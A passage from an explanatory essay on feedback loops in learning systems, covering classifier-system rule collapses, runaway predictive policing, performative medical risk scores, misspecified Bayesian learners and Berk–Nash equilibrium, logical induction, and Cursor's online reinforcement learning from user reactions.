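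In a corridor of six squares, the system learned the route and kept to it. With nine squares, it had brief lapses. With ten, one lapse was almost as bad as its performance before any learning. Beyond eleven squares, its worst spells took more steps than random wandering would. With fourteen squares, it rarely came near the best possible average of 7.5 steps. In one run with thirteen squares, it did worse than random for about 500 trials in a row, starting around trial 8,520. The corridor stayed the same throughout each run, so only the rules and their strengths can have changed.

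Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to two causes. One was that the system kept too many rules for squares near the food. Every trial passes through the last square, but in a fourteen-square corridor only one trial in fourteen starts at the far end. Discounting also makes the reward at the far end about 85 times smaller. Rules for the near squares therefore grew strong and multiplied, and the system deleted weak rules for distant squares to make room. If it deleted the last rule for a square, it had to create a new one with a random move, which was right one time in eight.

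This explains one bad trial but not 500. To finish the trial, the system must have found a correct move for every square, so the next trial should have gone well. The second cause, overgeneral rules, explains the longer failures. The second and seventh squares from the food differ in only two of their eight neighbours. A rule that didn't check those two neighbours matched both squares, although the right move was south in one and north in the other.

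The payoffs strongly favour such an overgeneral rule. At the discount Cliff and Ross used, the right move is worth about 710 at the second square and 128 at the seventh. In a fourteen-square corridor, the second square also comes up more often than the seventh. Even if the overgeneral rule earned nothing at the seventh square, its average would be about 440, more than three times the value of the specialist rule that moves correctly there.

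Cliff and Ross trained ZCS for 5,000 trials on a corridor of four squares, then examined its rules on the full corridor of eighteen. Because ZCS had not been trained on the other fourteen squares, its rules should not have strongly favored any move there. But overgeneral rules strongly recommended a wrong move in eight of those squares, and in another, such a rule happened to recommend the right one. Cliff and Ross concluded that ranking rules by accuracy should make the system more robust.

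### Scoring rules by how well they predict

Wilson's XCS, proposed in 1995, scored rules by how accurately they predicted reward, which was partly a return to an older idea. According to Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), the first classifier system, which Holland built with Judith Reitman in 1978, sharply cut the score of any rule that predicted more reward than it received. Two years later, Holland replaced this scoring method with strength and the bucket brigade, because the older system could keep only one or a few rules at a time. Bull thinks that, with hindsight, the most significant effect of the change may have been the loss of the emphasis on accuracy.

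XCS separates two jobs that strength used to do together. Each rule has a predicted payoff, which helps to choose the action, and a fitness, which governs how often the genetic algorithm copies it and how much its prediction counts. Fitness depends on the rule's error, the average distance between its prediction and what it actually earned. *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) gives the usual formula:

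- accuracy = 1, if the error is below a tolerance ε₀
- accuracy = α × (error ÷ ε₀)^(−ν), otherwise

XCS then divides a rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all the rules that recommended the same action in the same situation. The rule's fitness is a running average of the result.

With A and B equally common, the general rule predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time. If ε₀ is 10, α is 0.1 and ν is 5, its accuracy is about 3 in 10 billion. It competes with two specialized rules that also go left, one predicting 1,000 in A and the other predicting 0 in B. Both are exactly right, so they have an accuracy of 1 and receive almost all the fitness. In B, the system then compares 0 for going left with 300 for going right, and goes right.

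When A falls to 20% of cases, the general rule's prediction drops to 200 and its average error to 320. Its accuracy is still only about 3 in a billion. The specialists' predictions of 1,000, 0 and 300 don't depend on how common A is, so the cycle never starts. XCS also keeps the rule that correctly predicts a payoff of 0, while a strength-based system would soon delete it. Once XCS has tried a bad move, it therefore has a lasting record of what that move pays.

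### What accuracy doesn't fix

Accuracy-based scoring assumes that a correct rule can predict its payoff closely. Kovacs shows that XCS has its own weakness when payoffs vary more in some situations than in others, producing rules he calls fit overgenerals.

For example, suppose situations C and D are equally common, and an action earns a reward of 0 or 600 with equal chances in C and always earns 100 in D. A rule specific to C correctly predicts the average reward of 300, but each individual reward differs from that by 300. A general rule covering both situations predicts 200, and its average error is only 200 because its errors in D are small. With the settings above, the general rule accounts for about 88% of the total accuracy in C, so the system's estimate for the action falls well below 300. If another action in C reliably earns 250, XCS will probably choose it, although the first action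 earns more on average.

In noisy tasks, strength can therefore be the better guide. Bull cites work in which ZCS outperformed XCS in some kinds of noisy task, and other work in which it performed optimally on several well-known test problems, though only with careful tuning of some of its settings. This limits what the corridor experiments show, because Cliff and Ross kept the same settings for every length. But a system whose settings must be adjusted to the length of the corridor is hard to rely on when the length isn't known in advance.

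A real change in payoffs also causes problems for accuracy scores. If the specialist in B starts earning 200 instead of 300, its move may still be the best available, but its prediction is now off by 100. At a step size of 0.1, its measured error stays at or above the tolerance of 10 for its next 34 uses. During that time XCS treats a correct rule as inaccurate, just as it would treat an overgeneral rule.

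Long sequences also remain difficult, because the predictions for early steps depend on the predictions for later ones, and ordinary XCS passes reward back one step at a time. In *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, Drugowitsch and Barry proposed updating several earlier steps at once, expecting the reward to reach the early steps faster.

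## Crime prediction that learns from its own patrols

In the cases so far, a learner's errors have either persisted or cycled. Errors can also grow when acting on a prediction creates more evidence for it, as can happen with software that predicts where crimes will occur.

Such software ranks small areas of a city by how much crime it expects there, and the police send extra patrols to the areas at the top. PredPol, one of the best-known systems, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula:

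predicted rate = base rate + sum over past incidents in the area of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Each incident adds θ further expected incidents in total, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Residents reported some of the recorded incidents, and officers discovered others on patrol. The formula counts both kinds the same way, even though the discovered incidents are choice-dependent data, since they come only from places where the police went.

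### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

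Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next recorded crime is in A with probability 2/3. After two recorded crimes, the possible results are:

- 3 red and 1 black: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- 2 red and 2 black: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3
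- 1 red and 3 black: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The pattern continues, so after 100 recorded crimes all 101 possible splits are equally likely. Each new ball shifts the share less than the one before, and the share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In half of all runs, one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

A longer history makes extreme results less likely. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the long-run share follows a Beta(10,10) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped and centred on one half. About 93% of runs end with A getting between 30% and 70% of the patrols, compared with 40% of runs that start with one ball of each colour. But further patrols don't bring the share back to half. If the officer instead chose the district each morning by tossing a fair coin, the records would eventually show that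 the districts are the same.

### A small difference in crime

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn ends up sending every patrol there.

This happens because B's extra crime produces more records per visit, and those records lead to more visits. When the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are black. Once 52.4% of all the balls are black, 54.8% of new ones are, and so on. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, so its overall share keeps rising.

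If we ignore chance and start from ten balls each, with crime rates of 10% in district A and 11% in district B, B reaches 90% of the patrols only after about 350 billion recorded crimes. If B's rate were double A's, it would take about 900. A real city with rates of 10% and 11% would therefore look much like the equal case, with early luck deciding most of the split. The runaway matters in practice when rates differ more, or when the system forgets old records. Forgetting keeps the urn small, so each new record has more influence.

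Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most past incidents started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on its share of the incidents, the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share of patrols rose to 100%.

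Crimes that residents report reduce the effect, because they enter the records no matter where the officer goes. The last column of this table uses the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, with discovered and reported incidents weighted equally.

| Crime rates in the two districts | Correct share for the busier one | Long-run share, discovered crimes only | Long-run share, with reported crimes |
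|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0.10 | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 3.69 and 2.82 | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| 3.69 and 2.36 | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

With reported crimes included, the error is a few percentage points, but this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect how much they report. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's formula instead of the urn, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

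### Discounting what patrols were likely to find

The proposed correction draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the system drops 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. Write x for A's share of the balls. On any day, the chance of adding a red ball for A is x × (A's crime rate) × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black ball for B is (1 − x) × (B's crime rate) × x. Since x(1 − x) appears in both, new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. This method is closely related to the weighting by probability of trial that corrects a learner with two options.

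A police department could filter PredPol's input in this way without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulated year 300 times. PredPol's predictions varied widely from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the correct share with it, though they were still noisy.

Like weighting, the correction works only if every district has some chance of being patrolled. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in every district. If they stop and search more people in district A, they will find more crime per visit, and the corrected system will learn that inflated rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work without this assumption.

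### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Lum and Isaac asked what PredPol would do if police records were already skewed. They used a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

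Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at black people at about twice the rate for white people, and at people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. In this run, the algorithm only reproduced a skew that was already in the records. To study feedback, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted areas and elsewhere then kept growing.

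The Markup (2021) notes that no police force acted on these predictions, and the 20% was an assumption. Critics have also questioned whether a survey can show where drug crime happens. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, replies that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey estimates. If officers find extra crime where the algorithm sends them, even representative records will become unrepresentative. HRDAG is right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect depends on how much extra crime officers find.

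### The trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the original report of this experiment. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, several of that report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

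The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly on algorithm days either. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
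|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

These results are evidence against a large, immediate racial effect from switching to the algorithm. Smaller effects would be hard to detect with so few arrests. In Southwest's boxes, for instance, black people made up 70% of arrests on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days, and chance could easily explain the difference.

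The trial could not really test the runaway loop. The algorithm learned from reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not from arrests, so officers' own discoveries were unlikely to influence it much. Days with each kind of map also alternated at random within each division, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it can't reveal a bias they share. Brantingham and colleagues say that their results don't show whether the arrests were themselves biased, and that pessimism may be warranted if a system learns from arrests or from crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

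In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols guided by PredPol or by one of two simpler methods that map where past crimes were densest. They tested eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. PredPol had the best average detection rate in seven scenarios, but its patrols became less evenly matched to crime across neighbourhoods in all eight. The same happened in six scenarios with a map of the past month's crimes and in three with a map of crimes from a year or more.

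Patrols drifted towards mostly black neighbourhoods when PredPol learned from aggravated assaults, but towards mostly white ones in most scenarios when it learned from all crimes. The drift could also pause or reverse for a time when reported crime shifted, unlike the steady growth in the urn with unequal rates. The simulation treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so it does not account for any bias already in them.

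### Risk scores that change the risk

Patrols tend to increase recorded crime, but doctors who act on a risk score usually make the predicted event less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that *performative prediction* is the general term for predictions that change what they predict.

In Scotland, a national score called SPARRA estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors can use it to plan extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained the fourth version on records of about 4.8 million people, collected while the third version was in use. The new score was more accurate on these records. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more went on to have an emergency admission than among the old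 score's top 50,000. But if the old score had prompted doctors to help people with some risk factor, that factor would look less dangerous in the new data. Replacing the old score could then deprive those people of the care that had helped them. Liley, Bohner and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which is slightly less accurate.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proves that if developers keep retraining this way, the score either settles at a value that matches the risk remaining after doctors act on it or ends up swinging between two values. For example, suppose a patient has a 40% risk without help, and doctors reduce the risk by a percentage equal to the score. With a score of 40%, the risk falls to 24%. Retraining makes 24% the new score,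 so doctors do less and the risk rises to 30.4%. The next rounds give 27.8% and 28.9%, and the score settles at about 28.6%. That score is accurate, but the patient's risk is higher than the 24% under the original score.

Suppose doctors treat only patients with a score above 20%, and treatment lowers this patient's risk from 40% to 10%. The next version of the model gives a score of 10%, so treatment stops. The version after that gives 40% again, so the patient gets treatment under every other version.

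Medical predictions can also reinforce themselves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that certain transplant patients have a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%. These patients die without it, and after retraining the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the records can't show that it would now help such patients.

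Ordinary accuracy checks can miss such harm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes tests on hospital records in which repeated updates could increase false alarms while the review's usual summary measure of accuracy looked stable. In these tests, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that if a model's predicted risks match the observed risks both before and after it goes into use, the model is useless for decisions because using it has not changed those risks.

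One remedy is to leave a random group of patients without a score and train the next version only on them. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) explains that developers must set up this group deliberately. They can't use patients who were scored but not treated, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Patients in the group miss any help the score would have prompted, so the group should be no larger than training the next version requires.

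## A seller learning demand with the wrong model

The learners in the earlier cases used crude methods, such as plain averages, strengths and counts of recorded crimes, which might explain their errors. An ideal Bayesian reasoner is a fairer test of whether experience must make beliefs settle. It assigns each hypothesis about the world a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under those hypotheses. The reasoner's beliefs can still fluctuate forever in an unchanging world. Whether they do depends mostly on whether one of the hypotheses is true.

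### When the truth is among the hypotheses

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who start with different beliefs and then watch the same data for ever. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if the first person gives some probability to every event that the second thinks possible, the first person's forecasts of the whole future will come to agree with the second's. If the second person's beliefs are the truth, the theorem guarantees that a learner who starts by giving some probability to everything that can really happen will end up making correct predictions.

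A learner can give some probability to every finite run of outcomes and still fail the condition. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the learner is certain that it is fair. The learner then gives no probability to the share of heads tending to 60%, which is bound to happen. Giving even 1% to the hypothesis "60% heads" would satisfy the condition. A learner who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias gives no weight to exactly 60%, so the theorem doesn't apply, although in this simple case the forecast for the next toss still tends to 60%.

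The theorem also covers only predictions of what the learner will actually see. Suppose a seller has no costs, and average daily sales at a price of p dollars are 22 − 2.5p. The best price is $4.40, which brings in an average of $48.40 a day. The seller considers this true line and one other, 24 − 3p, for which the best price would be $4, and always charges the best price for the more probable one. If the wrong line ever becomes the more probable, the seller charges $4. Both lines predict average sales of 12 a day at that price, so later sales can't change the odds, and the seller keeps charging $4.

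Economists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium, as Esponda and Pouzo (2026) describe in their review, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. The learner is right about the consequences of what they do but may be wrong about everything else. The greedy learner with two options got stuck in much the same way.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth a *misspecified model*. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that beliefs then gather on a set of hypotheses that may contain more than one, and that they need not converge within it. The hypotheses that survive are those closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

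divergence of a hypothesis = average of ln(true probability of the outcome ÷ probability under the hypothesis)

The average is over outcomes as they really occur. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% chance of heads. The divergence is about 0.02 for 60% and 0.087 for 30%, the next best. Each toss therefore adds, on average, about 0.067 to the logarithm of the odds of 60% over 30%, and 100 tosses typically move those odds from even to about 800 to 1. The learner becomes certain of the false 60% figure, but the belief is stable. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to sets of hypotheses too rich to describe with a fixed number of parameters.

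Now suppose the learner considers only 25% and 75%, which are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75% and each tail divides them by three, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. With a fair coin, this difference keeps returning to zero and eventually passes any limit in both directions. A lead of five heads makes the odds 243 to 1 in favour of 75%. The learner will therefore switch forever between being almost certain of 75% and almost certain of 25%, even though neither the coin nor the way the data arrive changes.

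An exact tie like this would be a rare coincidence. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the learner would eventually settle on 75%. But when the learner's own actions affect the data, those actions can keep producing a tie.

### A price that never settles

Suppose true demand is still 22 − 2.5p, but the seller considers only two lines. The flat line is 16 − p, with a best price of $8, and the steep line is 20 − 2.5p, with a best price of $4. Each morning the seller charges the best price for whichever line is currently more probable.

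| | At $8 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|
| True average sales | 2 | 12 |
| Sales if the flat line were true | 8 | 12 |
| Sales if the steep line were true | 0 | 10 |
| True average revenue | $16 | $48 |

If the seller believes the flat line and charges $8, sales are much closer to what the steep line predicts. If the seller believes the steep line and charges $4, sales match the flat line, so acting on either belief produces evidence for the other.

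If daily sales vary around their average by a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each day changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) between the lines by half the difference between their squared errors, divided by σ². On average this gives

- at $8: (6² − 2²) ÷ 2σ² = 16/σ² towards the steep line
- at $4: (2² − 0²) ÷ 2σ² = 2/σ² towards the flat line

One day at $8 therefore undoes about eight days at $4. With σ = 4, and ignoring random variation, the log-odds move by 1 after a day at $8 and by 0.125 after a day at $4. If the flat line starts with a probability of 52.5%, a day at $8 lowers that probability to 28.9%. Seven days at $4 raise it to 49.4%, and an eighth returns it to 52.5%, so the seller goes back to $8.

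Random variation makes the spells irregular, because one day's sales at $8 can easily move the log-odds by 2 more or less than the average. But whichever line is ahead, sales on average favor the other, so over time the seller still spends about eight days at $4 for each day at $8. The swings don't die down, because under Bayes' rule a day's sales count as much in the tenth year as in the first week, and the evidence for one line keeps cancelling the evidence for the other.

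The seller earns $44.44 a day on average, compared with $48 if it kept its price at $4. A much cruder learner that averaged its revenue at each price would do better. After a few days at each price, it would find roughly $48 and $16, and would stay at $4.

The trouble also arises if the seller can charge any price and picks the one with the highest expected revenue, weighing both lines by their probabilities. The price then varies between $4 and $8 as those probabilities change. At about $5.33 the flat line predicts 2 sales too many and the steep line 2 too few, so on average the evidence favours neither. Above that price it favours the steep line, which lowers the price, and below that price it favours the flat line, which raises it. The price hovers around $5.33 without settling, because the lines still predict different sales and each day's result changes their probabilities.

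### Nyarko's monopolist

Nyarko (1991) proved in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand may never settle on a price, although the price converges to the best one if the model is right. His seller considers a range of demand lines, so it doesn't flip between two fixed theories.

Esponda and Pouzo give an example based on Nyarko's. The seller can charge 2 or 10, and sales at those prices average 34 and 2. The demand line through both points is 42 − 4p, where p is the price, but the seller considers only lines with intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. If the price is always 2, the line that fits best is 40 − 3p. It predicts revenue of 68 at a price of 2 and 100 at a price of 10, so the seller raises the price. If the price is always 10, every line that fits best predicts revenue of 20 at that price and more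 than 53 at a price of 2, so the seller lowers it.

In the long run, the seller charges 10 one time in 36. The line that best fits this mix of data is 40 − (10/3)p, which predicts the same revenue of 66.7 at both prices. If the seller has charged 10 less often than that, the best-fitting line predicts more revenue at 10, so the seller charges it more. If the seller has charged 10 more often, the line predicts more revenue at the low price, so the seller charges 10 less. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) developed this method of tracking how often a learner takes each action, which works even if the actions never settle.

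In this case the seller's belief settles on a single demand line as the share of high prices approaches 1/36. The price keeps changing only because that line leaves the seller almost indifferent between the high and low prices. Whether the seller counts as stable therefore depends on whether one looks at its beliefs or its prices. The belief is also wrong, since the seller expects to sell 6.7 at a price of 10 but actually sells 2.

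### Resting points

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of where such a learner can come to rest. A way of acting is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Given the belief, the learner can't expect to do better by acting differently.
2. The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data this way of acting produces.

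Here the belief need only be the best available given the data that the learner's own actions produce, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires a correct belief.

The review by Esponda and Pouzo includes a worker who overrates their own ability. Output is (ability + effort) × return, plus some random variation, and the worker has to learn the return. Suppose the worker's ability is 1 but they are sure it is 3, the true return is 2, and effort costs half its square, so the best effort equals the return. The worker starts with the correct belief about the return and so chooses the best effort, 2. They expect an output of (3 + 2) × 2 = 10 and get (1 + 2) × 2 = 6. Still sure of their ability, they conclude that the return is 6/5 = 1.2 and cut their effort to 1.2. Output falls to 4.4, from which they infer a return of 1.05.

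The process ends at an effort of 1 and a believed return of 1. The worker now expects an output of (3 + 1) × 1 = 4 and gets (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. The predictions are right on average, so more data will not correct the belief. Output minus the cost of effort has fallen from 4 to 3.5, so learning has made the worker worse off.

Neither $4 nor $8 alone is an equilibrium for the seller with the flat and steep lines. If these are the only prices allowed, then in equilibrium the seller charges $8 on one day in nine and $4 on the rest. Both lines then have an average squared error of 4, and the two prices look equally profitable if the seller gives the flat line a probability of 5/7. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium, possibly a mixture, always exists when the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite. They also prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but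 they do not prove that it will converge.

### Which resting points learners reach

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that a learner can fail to settle at an equilibrium even when it is the only one. In their example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they are spread either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The low range implies 37.5% and the high range 62.5%, so they fit equally well. A price of 5 is best if the high range is right, which makes it an equilibrium, but a price of 4 is best if the low range is right.

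While the seller charges 5, the odds between the ranges wander, as they did for the learner with the fair coin. Eventually a run of customers who don't buy makes the low range more probable, and the seller drops the price to 4. At that price 75% of customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the seller soon raises the price back to 5 and the cycle repeats.

Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such cases by adding a requirement they call uniformity. Roughly, the action must be a best choice under every best-fitting hypothesis, not just one. They prove that a learner's action can settle only at a uniform equilibrium, and Nyarko's result follows because his example has none. They also prove that if an action is the single best choice under every belief that the best-fitting hypotheses allow, a learner whose beliefs start close enough to those hypotheses will settle on it with a probability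 as close to 1 as one likes.

Early luck can still decide where a learner settles. In another example, a seller chooses low or high output, and a rival sees the choice and responds. The rival produces a lot two-thirds of the time when the seller's output is low, but one-third of the time when it is high. High output earns the seller 2.33 on average, and low output earns 1.83. But the seller believes that the rival chooses without seeing the seller's output.

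A seller who has been producing little sees the rival produce a lot two times in three and assumes this would continue if the seller produced more. High output would then earn only 1.67, so the seller stays with low output. A seller who has been producing a lot sees the opposite and stays with high output. In both cases, the seller's belief correctly predicts the rival's behaviour at the output the seller has chosen. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that each outcome has some chance of happening, whatever nonzero probabilities the seller initially gives to the rival strategies it considers possible.

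Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that learning does converge in some problems where actions and hypotheses vary continuously and a single number can summarise the learner's beliefs. The worker's problem is of this type because the worker is learning only about the return.

Even a very small error in the model can have a large effect. The review by Esponda and Pouzo describes someone who learns from successes and failures whether their ability is low or high. The chance of success is effort × ability plus a base rate, which the person slightly underestimates. Effort is worthwhile only for what it reveals about ability, so the person makes less effort as they become surer. With very little effort, ability hardly affects the results, but successes are still slightly more common than the person expects. The person can explain the extra successes only by high ability, so a belief in low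 ability can't last, even if it is true. An underestimate of any size has this effect, provided effort falls close enough to zero.

### What would correct the seller

More exploration wouldn't help, because the seller already tries both prices regularly. Planning ahead may make things worse. Esponda and Pouzo cite work showing that a learner with a wrong model may keep experimenting forever if it cares about the future, in cases where a short-sighted learner would settle.

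The seller needs a better set of hypotheses, such as one that adds the true demand line, 22 − 2.5p, to the other two. Sales at every price then favor the true line over the steep one. The flat line predicts the same demand as the true line only at $4, but the seller charges $8 when the flat line seems most likely and $4.40 when the true line does. Sales at either price are evidence against the flat line, so the seller ends up charging $4.40.

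The seller could check each line against sales at each price without knowing the true demand. When the seller believes the flat line, sales at $8 average 2 instead of the predicted 8, so a few days of sales would show that something is wrong. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. Research on Berk–Nash equilibrium generally assumes that learners don't question their model either, although economists have begun to study which wrong models people would abandon.

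### Beliefs that nobody can profit from

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for good reasoning that doesn't require the truth to be among a set of hypotheses. The paper covers uncertainty about logical facts, such as a distant digit of π, which a reasoner could work out with enough time. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it requires any consequence of a statement to be at least as probable as the statement itself. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

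Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner will buy or sell shares at its current probability. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) program can carry out makes unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

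Suppose the reasoner always priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell one share for each new digit, collecting 30 cents and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The trader would make an average of 20 cents a share, with no limit on the total profit. A logical inductor can't leave such an opportunity open forever, so if no fast program can predict the digits, its prices for these statements must approach 10 cents.

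The seller with the flat and steep lines would fail a similar test. When σ is 4 and the price is $4, the chance of selling more than 10 units is really about 69%. But the seller charges $4 only when it considers the steep line more probable, and it then estimates this chance at below 60%. Someone who bet on "more than 10" at the seller's odds every time the price was $4 would keep making money. The seller can't learn this because its hypotheses rule it out, whereas in the market a single trader who noticed the pattern would be enough to correct the error.

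Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets their criterion and prove that the criterion implies several kinds of stability. The algorithm's probabilities converge and are logically consistent in the limit. It learns patterns among logical statements that a fast program could generate, often long before it could check the statements one by one. Its estimates of its own current probabilities also become accurate, and it comes to treat its future beliefs as more reliable than its present ones. This last result applies to beliefs about facts, and whether a change in a reasoner's values could also count as learning is a separate question.

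The algorithm doesn't choose actions or even decide what to think about next, so it offers no direct remedy for choice-dependent data. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that it uses resources inefficiently and is theoretically interesting but impractical. Their results hold only in the limit, or come with poor bounds on how long they take. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, the whole sequence would still meet the criterion, so no finite record of a reasoner's predictions can show whether it is a logical inductor.

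## Assistants retrained on their users' reactions

The seller with the wrong demand lines could count its revenue, but a company that runs an AI assistant cannot directly measure whether an answer helped. It sees only users' reactions, such as keeping or deleting suggested code, pressing thumbs-up, complaining, or coming back the next day. Several companies now turn these reactions into rewards and retrain their models on them. The data are uncontrolled, because the company does not choose what users ask, and choice-dependent, because users can react only to what the model gave them.

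### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Tab, guesses what a programmer will do next and offers it as a suggestion, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion is worth on average

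0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning. Its choices vary somewhat at random, and each update makes high-reward choices more likely and low-reward choices less likely.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model interrupted users with 100 suggestions and they accepted 30, the new one would interrupt them with 79 and they would still accept about 30.

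In March 2026, Cursor described a similar cycle for Composer, its model for larger coding jobs. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain, it has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.
2. Cursor distils billions of tokens (fragments of words) from these interactions into rewards.
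3. It adjusts all the model's weights to favour what earned high rewards.
4. It runs test suites to check that the new version is not significantly worse than the last.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

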